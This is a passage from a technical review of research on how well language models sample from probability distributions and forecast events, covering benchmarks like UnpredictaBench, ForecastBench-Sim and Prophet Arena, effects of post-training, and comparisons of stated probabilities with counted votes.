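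*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 448 tasks. Some prompts name a distribution and its parameters. Others only describe a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components with different failure rates, and the model has to give one possible number of failures. Others show a short program that uses random numbers, and the model has to give a possible output. In the last two kinds, the model has to work out the distribution before sampling from it, which is closer to forecasting.

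Each model answered every task in 100 separate calls. A statistical test compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. The standard was lenient, since a model failed only if chance would produce such a mismatch less than once in 10,000 times. A real random-number generator passes every task.

| Model | Tasks passed with 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 32.6% |
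| GPT-4o | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% |

These experiments show no sign that newer or generally stronger models sample better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of tasks when the test used only two of its answers, but under 5% when it used a hundred. Its individual answers were plausible, but together they had the wrong spread. Finding two or three rollouts realistic is therefore very weak evidence that a count over many would be right.

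Reasoning before answering helped slightly. On the tasks in text and code, it added 1.0 points for Nemotron 3 Super, 2.3 for Qwen3-32B and 3.5 for DeepSeek V3.2, but nothing for Qwen3.5-35B. Qwen3.5-35B's reasoning traces contained a wider range of candidate numbers than its final answers, which kept repeating one value. Abaskohi and colleagues capped each reply at 4,096 tokens, so longer reasoning might help more. Asking for ten values per call helped much more, raising Nemotron 3 Super's score from 35% to 52%, although asking for 35 lost most of that gain.

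These tests don't include models released since mid-2026. But Foster found that current reasoning models nearly always pick an option they should pick two-thirds of the time, which suggests that the problem has persisted.

### Where the repetition comes from

The repetition comes from the model's token probabilities, which are set before the software draws a token. A model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. If two tokens' logits differ by g, the token with the higher logit is e^g times as likely as the other. A 70/30 choice between A and B needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. In GPT-4o, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. The gap was 6.5 when they left the odds out of the prompt, so including the odds moved the model further from 70/30.

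Raising the temperature to T divides the gap by T. Shrinking the gap from 14.75 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At a temperature of 2, B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports results at temperatures up to 10 for models that allow them. The samples still failed the tests, and many replies no longer contained a usable number. Moderate increases help models whose answers are only somewhat too narrow. For example, Nemotron 3 Super's score on UnpredictaBench rose from 34% at temperature 1 to 40% at 1.2.

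Post-training seems to cause much of the error. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Mean TV rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

For OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy of the model from every stage, the error grew each time:

| OLMo-2 after | Mean TV |
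|---|---|
| Pretraining (base model) | 0.236 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 0.321 |
| Training on preferences between replies | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

Two further experiments suggest that learning to follow instructions causes this, rather than extra training in general. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the Qwen2.5 assistant and adds trillions of tokens of ordinary training, yet its error was slightly lower than the base model's (0.17 against 0.20). Jang and colleagues also took the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned version, and added different amounts of it to the base model. With Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.20 with none of the difference to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125%. The prompt stayed the same, so only the weights could explain the rise.

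*3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, which calculated exact probabilities instead of counting samples, found uneven number choices that fit this pattern. Tuning made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models. The change was largest in Gemma-3-4B, whose total variation distance from uniform for a number from 1 to 30 rose from 0.135 to 0.966, with nearly all of the probability on 17. The most likely number after tuning differs between models. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 17 in the base version but is 15 in the tuned version, with a probability of 99%.

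The tuned models also almost never choose multiples of 10, while base models choose them about as often as they should. A similar habit could explain why a narrated total is 637 rather than 650, but this experiment covered only single numbers up to 100.

In UnpredictaBench, two small models passed fewer of the same tasks after tuning than as base models. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 11.3% to 2.8%, and Ministral 3 3B from 17.8% to 16.6%. These figures conflict with the statement by Abaskohi and colleagues that tuning slightly improved the scores of three small models.

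The proposal to let a base model continue a story many times and count the endings depends on the model sampling accurately. Base models generally sample better than tuned assistants, but still not well. The three that Jang and colleagues tested missed the 70/30 split by 15, 3 and 8 percentage points, and all three missed the uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30. Tuning doesn't always make sampling worse. The Llama assistant came within 2 points of the 70/30 split, which its base model missed by 15.

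### Surveys, where the prompt does not give the answer

Opinion surveys have known results that researchers can leave out of the prompt. Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it a survey question, and pool the answers over many such personas. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o for 100 five-point-scale questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using 100 personas per question. They compared the pooled answers with those of the real respondents.

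The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the correct distribution. The distance was 0.22 when a single call asked for the distribution of answers, without personas. Meister and colleagues had earlier found that asking for the distribution was also more accurate on opinion questions. Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the individual calls. When they repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, 57 of the combinations produced the same answer every time.

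Pooling such answers exaggerates the most common view, just as a yes-or-no vote does. Better personas cannot fix this. When Jang and colleagues matched the personas to the people who had answered each question, the error was 0.48, no lower than before.

Descriptions were more accurate than personas even where GPT-4o knew public opinion less well. On the 25 questions it described worst, the descriptions had an error of 0.34, against 0.49 for the personas.

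GPT-4o reproduced a distribution almost perfectly when the prompt contained it (0.03 for coins) but much less accurately when it had to supply the distribution itself (0.22 for surveys), and this difference matters more for forecasting. The published results of these past surveys may also have been in its training text, an advantage it wouldn't have on a question about the future. Jang and colleagues warn that no one can verify a description in advance for a population without survey data.

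Changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt from call to call made the personas' answers more varied and reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. In two open models that allowed the comparison, the pooled answers moved closer to the distribution that the same model gave when asked to describe it, so better sampling mostly recovered what the model could have stated in one call.

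### Training a model to sample

If post-training makes sampling worse, different training might fix this. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which assigned a 68% probability to heads for a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each reply separately, but a single draw from a distribution can't be correct or incorrect. Scoring a group of replies as a whole also fails, because the study's algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If all the replies share one score, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing.

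Arabi and colleagues instead had the model write 64 replies to a prompt and gave each one the reward

2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other 63 replies with that outcome)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and 90% of the other replies are A. Another A gets a reward of 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4, and a B gets 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = +0.4. The model therefore learns to produce more B until the shares match the target, where the expected rewards are zero.

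They compared this with a more direct method, which trains the model's token probabilities to match the whole target distribution. These targets are called "soft" because they assign probability to several outcomes instead of one correct answer. They tested both methods on five families of distributions that neither had seen in training. The error below is the TV minus the TV a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws. The last two columns give the share of correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

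| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Soft targets | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for each reply | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Soft targets improved sampling but seriously harmed the model's other abilities. Training with the new reward took about one hour on one graphics processor and left those abilities almost unchanged, but the error was still large, at 0.376. On most of the kinds of distribution it had trained on, the model's error fell from 0.477 to 0.101. The coin's 68% fell to 4%, still eight times the correct 0.5%.

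A second round of training used country-level opinion surveys and draws from urns of colored balls. It reduced the error on new prompts of the same kind by 80% to 92% but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points. When the prompts left out the probabilities, and the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country, the error still fell by 56% to 69%.

This is the most promising result for anyone who wants to estimate probabilities by counting rollouts, because it shows that a model can learn to sample from a distribution it has inferred. But the training rewards the model for matching a distribution the researchers already know, and no such distribution is available for an election or a football match.

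The experiment also shows that a model that samples poorly from a distribution may not be able to describe it accurately either. The untrained model could name the type of distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of targets in five of the six families. But when Arabi and colleagues asked it to write out the probability of each outcome, the median TV was 0.71, as bad as for its draws. Describing a distribution accurately seems to require a larger model than this one.

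### Random numbers from outside the model

A simpler remedy is to give the model a random number generated outside it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Qwen3-32B could convert a random number between 0 and 1 in its prompt into a draw from a uniform or normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and its samples passed the statistical tests. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters failed on the normal distribution, which needs harder arithmetic.

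The randomness has to come from somewhere other than the model's own text. Larger models could work through a random-number algorithm by hand with over 90% accuracy if the prompt supplied a seed (the starting value). When the model had to choose the seed, its earlier biases returned. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a method where the model makes up a random string and calculates a draw from it, because repeated patterns in the strings bias the draws. The paper's own method adds several stages of arithmetic to correct for this, still without an outside source of randomness.

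Code tools mostly solve the problem, but separate calls can repeat the same values. Google's Gemini models wrote correct Python calls to a random-number generator, but the software that ran the code apparently started from the same seed each time. An instruction to seed the generator from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, while Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line. Calls made at almost the same moment could also favor certain numbers, because the clock gave them similar seeds. Running one program that simulates 1,000 matches avoids most of this trouble, because the generator advances after each draw.

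## Forecasts of simulated worlds whose true odds can be counted

In the experiments with coins and surveys, researchers knew the right distribution and could compare a model's answers with it. They can't do this for a real election or football match, because it happens only once and nobody can observe its true odds. But they can run a computer simulation of a city or an epidemic a thousand times from the same moment, with different random events each time, and count how often each outcome occurs.

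Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting test, *ForecastBench-Sim*, on this idea. The models stated their probabilities directly. A prompt asking them to narrate simulations instead might have produced different numbers. But a model also writes the total it reports from narrated simulations without counting anything, so the errors in these stated forecasts are a reasonable first guide to the errors in narrated ones.

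### Replaying the same moment

The test runs a simulator up to a chosen moment, the snapshot, and turns its state and history into a text report. The model reads the report and answers questions about what happens next. The simulator then continues from the snapshot 1,000 times, each time with a new random seed. The share of replays in which an event occurs estimates the event's true probability, q, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

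Suppose the model forecasts a 60% chance that a civilization in a strategy game will found at least eight new cities in the next 30 turns. This happens in 300 of the 1,000 replays, so q is 0.3. The model's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 in those 300 replays and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 in the other 700, which averages 0.30. A perfect forecast of 30% would average 0.21, because the outcome varies between replays. The model's excess score is the difference, 0.09, which equals (0.6 − 0.3)².

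The same subtraction works for any forecast f, since its expected Brier score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the uncertainty in the event, and subtracting it leaves only the forecaster's squared error. A single outcome could not isolate this error, because the event would occur in three cases out of ten, and the forecast of 60% would then score better than the perfect forecast of 30%.

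*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026), an earlier version of the test, used only one continuation of each game. Nine models had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, but with one continuation per game, nobody could tell how much of that error came from poor forecasts and how much from chance. The same models answered questions about the snapshot almost perfectly, so they had no trouble reading the reports.

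Squared errors say little about rare events. If q is 1.5%, a forecast of 5% has an excess score of only 0.001, although it is more than three times too high. For events with a true probability of 5% or less, Lee and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic score, measured in bits:

excess bits = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

For q = 1.5%, a forecast of 5% costs 0.03 bits and a forecast of 20% costs 0.24.

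### Three worlds and 24 models

Micropolis is the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity. Lee and colleagues let 15 of its cities run without a mayor, paused each one after 20 and 30 game years, and asked the models to forecast outcomes such as earthquakes, plane crashes and population up to ten years ahead. Five computer-controlled civilizations compete in FreeCiv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. The models read reports on eight games at turn 60 and forecast wars, conquests and discoveries up to turn 210. Starsim simulates the spread of a disease, and the study used four simulated worlds of 5,000 people each. The models saw the first 20 days and forecast new infections up to day 40 or day 60, with or without a vaccination campaign.

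The 24 models ranged from Meta's Llama 4 Scout to Anthropic's Claude Fable. Most ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, so the results may understate how well they could perform at higher settings.

The table compares the models with simple forecasts that need no language model. Each base rate is how often the answer to the same question was yes over the same horizon in replays of the other cities or games. For quantities such as population, the simple forecast adds the typical change in the other worlds to the current value. Lower scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a row.

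| World and questions | Simple forecast | Its excess score | Best model | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, mid-range probabilities | Base rate | 0.071 | 0.043 | 17 of 24 |
| City, rare events (bits) | Base rate | 0.124 | 0.048 | 16 of 24 |
| City, quantities | Typical change | 0.037 | 0.027 | 11 of 24 |
| Strategy game, mid-range probabilities | Base rate | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0 of 24 |
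| Strategy game, rare events (bits) | Base rate | 0.268 | 0.151 | 9 of 24 |
| Strategy game, quantities | Typical change | 0.070 | 0.402 | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic without vaccination | Typical change | 1.681 | 0.227 | 19 of 24 |
| Epidemic without vaccination | Equations for the disease | 0.414 | 0.227 | 7 of 24 |

### Rare events in the city

On 940 questions about rare events in the cities, the true probability averaged 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, so every model overestimated these events, though stronger models generally overestimated them less. A constant forecast of 5% would have beaten all 24 models, but a forecaster would have had no reason to choose it without knowing that no question in the set had a true probability above 5%.

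Part of this overestimation arises because Lee and colleagues selected questions by their true probability. A forecast for a 1.5% event can be far too high but never more than 1.5 points too low, so any forecaster who sometimes fails to recognize a rare event will overestimate such events on average. In the strategy game, even base rates counted from replays averaged 17% on a set of rare events whose true probabilities averaged 2%.

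Calibration is measured over questions grouped by forecast, so a well-calibrated model could still overestimate every event in a set chosen for being rare. A user who already has good reason to think an event is very unlikely should expect a model's probability for it to be too high, by an amount that depends partly on the prompt's exact wording.

On the 983 city questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, some models forecast too high on average and others too low. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 0.043. The square root of that score gives a typical error of about 21 percentage points, compared with 27 for the base rate.

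Nobody could have reduced this error to zero, because the replays start from the simulator's complete saved state and the report describes only part of it. For example, a fire station's location might determine whether a district burns down but be missing from the report. The size of this unavoidable error is unknown for the cities.

### A strategy game that no model forecast well

The strategy game was much harder. On 750 mid-range questions, the best model's typical error was 32 percentage points, and no model beat the base rate or even a constant forecast of 50%. The constant forecast had an advantage on these questions because Lee and colleagues spread the true probabilities evenly between 5% and 95%. Across all 1,100 yes-or-no questions, including rare and near-certain events, nine models beat the constant 50% forecast.

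The models had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their forecasts averaged 21% on the rare events, whose true probabilities averaged 2%, and 31% on the mid-range questions, whose true probabilities averaged 50%. On 50 near-certain events, with a true average of 98%, every model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Within the mid-range set, the correlation with the true probabilities was 0.19 for the models' forecasts and 0.47 for the base rate.

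A low reasoning setting explains little of this. Lee and colleagues tested seven models at the next higher setting on 200 of the mid-range questions. Five improved, but the largest improvement in excess score was 0.022, and all seven still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The check raised the setting by only one level and also changed the number of questions per prompt, so it doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do.

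The base rate also reflected information that the models lacked. It came from replays of seven other games, which show that civilizations usually grow a great deal after turn 60 and that conquests become common, although hardly any cities had changed hands by the time of the report. A model had to know about this later growth and conquest already or work it out from the rules. Even so, counting outcomes in the other games gave better forecasts than any model's reasoning about the game in question, so a user with a comparable record would do well to start with its base rates.

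### An epidemic and two equations

In the epidemic, the report contained everything needed for a good forecast. It gave the number of people infected so far, the number still infectious, about six contacts per person per day, the chance of transmission per contact, and an average infectious period of ten days. These are the inputs of the SIR model, a standard description of epidemics that divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. With S susceptible and I infectious people in a population of N, it says that

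new infections per day = 6p × S × I/N

recoveries per day = I/10

where p is the chance of transmission per contact. In one of the worlds, p was 0.03, 431 of the 5,000 people had caught the disease by day 20, and 327 were still infectious. The equations give 6 × 0.03 × 4,569 × 327/5,000, or about 54 new infections on the next day, and 33 recoveries. Repeating this, with updated values of S and I, up to day 40 or 60 gives a forecast. In all eight cases it came within 2% to 12% of the median replay.

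Without vaccination, only seven of the 24 models beat this calculation. The average excess error at day 40 was 272 people for the models and 88 for the equations. The equations were at a disadvantage because they produce a single number, which Lee and colleagues had to use for all five percentiles of the forecast, as if the outcome were certain.

All of the seven returned reasoning tokens, while eight other models returned none. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, scored best, using about 1,700 reasoning tokens per call. DeepSeek V4 Flash came second, using about 18,000 despite the low setting. The calculation takes many small steps, so models plausibly need room to write them out. But Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well with about 340 tokens, and the models differ in many other ways.

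A vaccination campaign on day 21 tested whether models could account for a change. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and all but one did better than they would have by repeating their own no-vaccine forecasts. Their errors were largest when the campaign reached 25% of people and smallest when it reached 90%, a level that left little of the epidemic to forecast.

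### Ranges that miss and facts that mislead

For quantities such as the number of cities captured, the models gave a range instead of a single probability. In the strategy game, the range between a model's 5th and 95th percentiles should contain 90% of the replays, but it contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. At least part of the problem was that the ranges were too low at the longest horizon, rather than too narrow. Outcomes there exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time, when they should do so at most 25% of the time.

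The errors sometimes go in the other direction. The June version cites an analysis of civilizations' treasuries in which about half of the outcomes at the longest horizons fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile. Widening only the upper end of every range would not correct these errors.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the same failure in real data. They asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in US states, using records of 1,339 seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. Twenty weeks ahead, the true number exceeded the forecast's 75th percentile 82% of the time, and every model tended to forecast too few cases. This is the best evidence that a failure in the simulated worlds also affects real forecasts, although it covers only one disease in one country.

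The models' rankings give weaker support. They correlated strongly with two leaderboards based on real questions (0.90 for Metaculus's FutureEval and 0.86 for Prophet Arena) but less with the live ForecastBench leaderboard (0.37). Once adjusted for the models' general capability, all three correlations were compatible with zero, so the agreement may only show that stronger models do better at most things.

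Another experiment bears more directly on rollouts, in which a model has to treat each event it invents as a fact and judge what would follow. Lee and colleagues tested a similar skill in the strategy game. After a model answered a question, they revealed one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization would lose at least three cities, and asked the question again. The new target was how often the event occurred in the replays where that fact held.

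When the fact changed the true probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Across all 400 pairs of questions and facts, the revised forecasts were on average no better than the original ones. They were slightly better for 344 pairs but clearly worse for the other 56, in which the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, such as a loss of cities followed by a question about the number of cities.

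The starting forecasts caused most of the error. A forecaster who started with the true probability and did not update it when the new fact was revealed would have had an excess score of 0.015, while the models averaged 0.119 after receiving the fact. If models' probabilities for the steps of a rollout are this inaccurate, counting outcomes across many rollouts would not give accurate odds, even with perfect sampling at each step. The epidemic results suggest that models can do much better when they have the rules.

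### When a model writes and runs the simulation

The true probabilities in this test come from running a simulation. A model that could run the same simulator from the same saved state would reproduce them almost exactly. No such simulator exists for real questions, so a model has to write one.

Ye and colleagues gave 12 models the means to do this in Forecast-Dojo, a collection of 1,568 past events from the prediction market Polymarket, and tested them on 230 of these events. The models could search a dated news archive, read articles and run Python code, including simulations. Access to these tools improved the Brier score of all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 0.650 to 0.554, while the market's own prices scored 0.498. (These scores add up the squared errors over all the options in a question, so they run higher than the ones used so far. Giving every option the same probability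 scores 0.771.)

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of simulation, because the models received search and code together. The pattern of the gains suggests that they came mainly from news. With tools, forecasts improved by 0.071 from one date to the next when a lot of new evidence had appeared in between, and by only 0.007 when little had. Without tools, forecasts hardly changed as the event approached.

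*AlphaBet*, which trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast with the same tools, allows a rougher comparison. The trained model scored 0.626 (lower is better) as an agent that could search and run code, and 0.628 with no tools and only the articles it had found. The untrained model did better from its articles alone (0.702) than as a full agent (0.731). Running code therefore seems to have added little to these forecasts. However, the experiment was designed to separate the value of the articles from the skill of the reader, and it did not single out questions where a simulation would be useful, such as those about the rest of a sports season.

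The training reward did affect calibration in *AlphaBet*. A common training algorithm compares several forecasts for the same question and divides each reward by how much the rewards vary within the group. This division made forecasts too extreme. Removing it improved the Brier score, mostly through better calibration, and did not significantly change how often the top choice was right. Neither study therefore provides good evidence that executed simulation improves calibration on real questions.

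### What the program assumes

An executed simulation fixes the sampling problems described in the previous section, but someone still has to choose the possible events, their probabilities, and how the events depend on each other.

Suppose a user asks whether a baseball team will win at least nine of its last ten games. The model writes a program that gives the team a 50% chance in each game. Over 100,000 simulated seasons, the estimate is about 1.1%, with a standard error of 0.03 points. Now suppose the team's true chance of winning each game is uncertain, and equally likely to be 40% or 60%. If the program draws this chance once and then uses it to simulate all ten games, the estimate is about 2.4%.

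Both programs give the team an average chance of 50% per game, and both sample correctly. One gives a higher figure because a team that turns out to be strong is strong in all ten games, which produces streaks. A model that leaves out this shared uncertainty usually makes extreme results look too rare, however many simulations it runs. A user can look for this error in the code, whereas a narrated simulation has no stated assumptions to check.

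The epidemic forecasts show how much the inputs matter. When Lee and colleagues started their SIR equations from the number infected on day 0 instead of the situation on day 20, the forecast got the timing of the epidemic wrong and scored far worse, even though the equations, transmission rate and length of infection were the same. The equations only approximate the simulator, which models each person's contacts and varies how long people stay infectious. Starting from the day-20 figures keeps any error from the first 20 days out of the forecast.

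Assumptions can also be tested against past results. *Pitwall* (2026), a system that writes briefings on motor-racing strategy, takes its probabilities from a Monte Carlo engine, a program that simulates a race many times with random variation. Its developers calibrated the engine and tested it on held-out data. This works because there are many races and they follow similar rules. A program that a model writes in a few seconds for a single question usually has no past results to be tested against.

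## Real questions: stated probabilities against counted yes-or-no answers

A real event happens only once, so researchers compare forecasting methods by checking their forecasts of many events against the outcomes. Yang and colleagues compared stated probabilities with counted answers on 100 events from Prophet Arena, their benchmark of live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Traders there buy contracts that pay $1 if something happens, so a price of 74 cents implies a probability of about 74%. Each event contains one or more yes-or-no questions, such as one for each team that could win a championship. The benchmark gives every model the same news summaries and current market prices.

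### One number against ten votes

Five models answered the questions in several ways. For the vote, each model answered each question yes or no ten times, and the share of yes answers became the forecast. In a weighted version, the model also gave a confidence score with each answer, and more confident answers counted more. Each cell below gives the Brier score, then the ECE, and lower is better for both.

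| Method | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.165 / 0.020 | 0.173 / 0.046 | 0.166 / 0.036 | 0.186 / 0.117 | 0.196 / 0.153 |
| Probabilities of yes and of no, combined | 0.158 / 0.023 | 0.165 / 0.028 | 0.164 / 0.031 | 0.180 / 0.101 | 0.203 / 0.140 |
| Share of yes in ten answers | 0.239 / 0.071 | 0.241 / 0.071 | 0.231 / 0.110 | 0.238 / 0.115 | 0.267 / 0.129 |
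| Ten answers weighted by confidence | 0.181 / 0.046 | 0.189 / 0.050 | 0.201 / 0.067 | 0.205 / 0.091 | 0.214 / 0.125 |

The vote had a worse Brier score than the stated probability in all five models, and it took ten times as many calls. Four of the models did only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, and Llama 4 Scout did worse.

The vote had a mixed effect on calibration. It raised the ECE of three models by 0.025 to 0.074, hardly changed Grok 4's and lowered Llama 4 Scout's. The stated probabilities of these last two models were already poorly calibrated on this set. An ECE from 100 events is also unreliable. On the full benchmark of 1,367 events, the ECE of Grok 4's stated probabilities was 0.043, compared with 0.117 on the 100 events, and GPT-5's was 0.042, compared with 0.020. The Brier scores are stronger evidence, because the vote raised them by 0.052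 to 0.074, while three rewordings of the standard prompt changed them by at most 0.010.

### Why the votes scored badly

Little of the loss comes from the fact, which Yang and colleagues point out, that ten answers can only produce probabilities in steps of 0.1. Rounding a forecast to the nearest 10% adds about 0.1²/12, or less than 0.001, to its expected Brier score. Chance variation in the ten answers would add p(1 − p)/10, which is at most 0.025, if a model answered yes exactly as often as its stated probability p implies. In every model, more than half of the loss must therefore come from the model answering yes at a different rate from the probability it states.

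We would expect this difference if models answer with their best guess. Before a match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, market prices implied about a 74% chance that Madrid would win. GPT-4o's stated probability was 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 79%. If either model instead gave its best guess ten times on whether Madrid would win, all ten answers would be yes, a vote share of 100%. If the true chance was 74%, the expected Brier score is 0.19 for a forecast of 74% and 0.26 for a forecast of 100%.

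The example also shows that the prices in the prompt favored stated probabilities. A model that has to give a number can copy or adjust the price, but a yes-or-no answer discards most of the information in the price. Without prices, the gap between the two methods might be smaller.

Best guesses are probably only part of the explanation. If the weighted vote is the share of total confidence that went to yes, ten yes answers still give 100%, however unsure the model was each time. But weighting improved every model's Brier score, by 0.030 to 0.058, so many of the votes were probably split. The weighted vote still had a worse Brier score than a single stated probability in all five models. It also relies on the model to state its confidence as a number.

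The vote's ECE may look surprisingly low next to its Brier score because the two scores weight questions differently. If all ten answers always agreed, every forecast would be 0% or 100%, and with the same weighting both scores would equal the share of wrong verdicts. But Yang and colleagues average the Brier score within each event first, while their ECE counts every yes-or-no question equally. An event with 30 possible winners contributes 30 questions to the ECE, and answering no to all of them is wrong only once. The full benchmark has about 53 questions per event, so its ECE mostly reflects how models treat unlikely outcomes.

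Counting votes makes more sense on exam questions, where the correct answer is fixed and the only uncertainty is whether the model can find it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement between the model's repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with being correct, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence. But stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few questions, all of these differences could be due to chance.

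### Asking for yes and for no

A model might lean towards yes whatever the question is. To cancel any such bias, Yang and colleagues used their two-call method, which averages the probability of yes with one minus the probability of no.

Suppose the true probability is q, and the model adds b to the probability of any statement in its prompt. It answers q + b for yes and 1 − q + b for no, and the combined forecast is

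½ × [(q + b) + 1 − (1 − q + b)] = q

Combining the two answers removes the model's tendency to agree with the prompt, but it cannot correct a mistaken view of the event. If the event's probability is q and the model overrates it by e, the model answers q + e for the event and 1 − q − e for its negation, so the combined forecast is still q + e.

Combining the two answers lowered the ECE of every model except GPT-5, and Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models are overconfident about yes. The evidence is weak, because the four improvements ranged from 0.005 to 0.018, and rewording the prompt alone changed the ECE by up to 0.019. Averaging two answers can also reduce random error even if the model doesn't lean towards yes. The sum of the two answers measures the lean more directly, because it equals 1 + 2b and so exceeds 100% only if the model leans towards yes.

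Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built checks of this kind from recent forecasting questions. They treat each stated probability as the price at which a model would buy a bet that pays $1 if the outcome happens. A model that gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1. Philosophers call this guaranteed loss a Dutch book. They ask for the probabilities both in one chat and in separate chats. Separate chats are a harder test because the model can't see its earlier answers.

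In Prophet Arena, models usually passed the easier version. When one reply covered a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes, the probabilities added up to about 100% for more than 99% of events in every model tested. Models were slightly less reliable when one outcome implied another. For example, Bitcoin can't be more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000, and the models' probabilities followed this order in 90% to almost 100% of comparisons. In Potash's newer experiments, the probabilities of alternatives also added up to nearly 100%, which suggests that any bias towards yes is now small, at least on short reasoning problems.

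Recent forecasts don't generally overestimate the chance of yes either. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75% were, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5. These results don't rule out a bias towards yes, because a model could have one and still underestimate how often trials finish. But subtracting a fixed amount from every predicted probability of yes would have made these forecasts less accurate.

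### How well calibrated stated probabilities are

Researchers first studied stated confidence on questions with known answers, work that Jhang (2026) reviews in *Hearsay or Fact?*. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Tian and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for four possible answers instead of one, with a probability for each. This improved calibration on two sets of questions and worsened it on a third. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites newer work that found reinforcement learning can worsen models' calibration.

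These studies measured confidence that an answer was correct. A model can be overconfident in this sense and still give reasonable probabilities for future events, particularly if its prompt contains market prices. Prophet Arena's full results to October 2025 include 23 models or model versions. The last column gives the average amount returned per dollar bet on whichever side the forecast favored at the market price.

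| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Returned per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 | $0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Market prices alone | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.234 | 0.118 | $0.90 |
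| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 | $0.88 |

Eighteen of the 23 models had a lower ECE than the market, but only two had a lower Brier score, and none made money. The best models were therefore well calibrated but had little information that traders lacked. Several beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but prices reflected late news sooner and were more accurate in the final hours. o3's advantage over DeepSeek-R1 came mainly from forecasts below 10% and above 90%, which were common and which o3 almost always got right.

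A model can be well calibrated on average but forecast poorly when it disagrees with the market. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) grouped bets by the gap between the model's probability and the market price. A gap of 70 points or more means the model gave at least 70% to the side it bet on, yet well under half of the bets with large gaps were correct in every model tested. Some groups still made a profit because a few unlikely wins paid so much; one bet against heavy rain in Dallas returned 1,900%. Someone who consults a model because its answer differs from the market's therefore has less reason to trust that answer than the model's overall ECE suggests.

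*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities that models gave for home wins, draws and away wins a day before football matches. The forecasts broadly matched observed frequencies, although they differed from them in several probability ranges. The calibration curves averaged the forecasts of seven model versions, so an individual model may have been less well calibrated.

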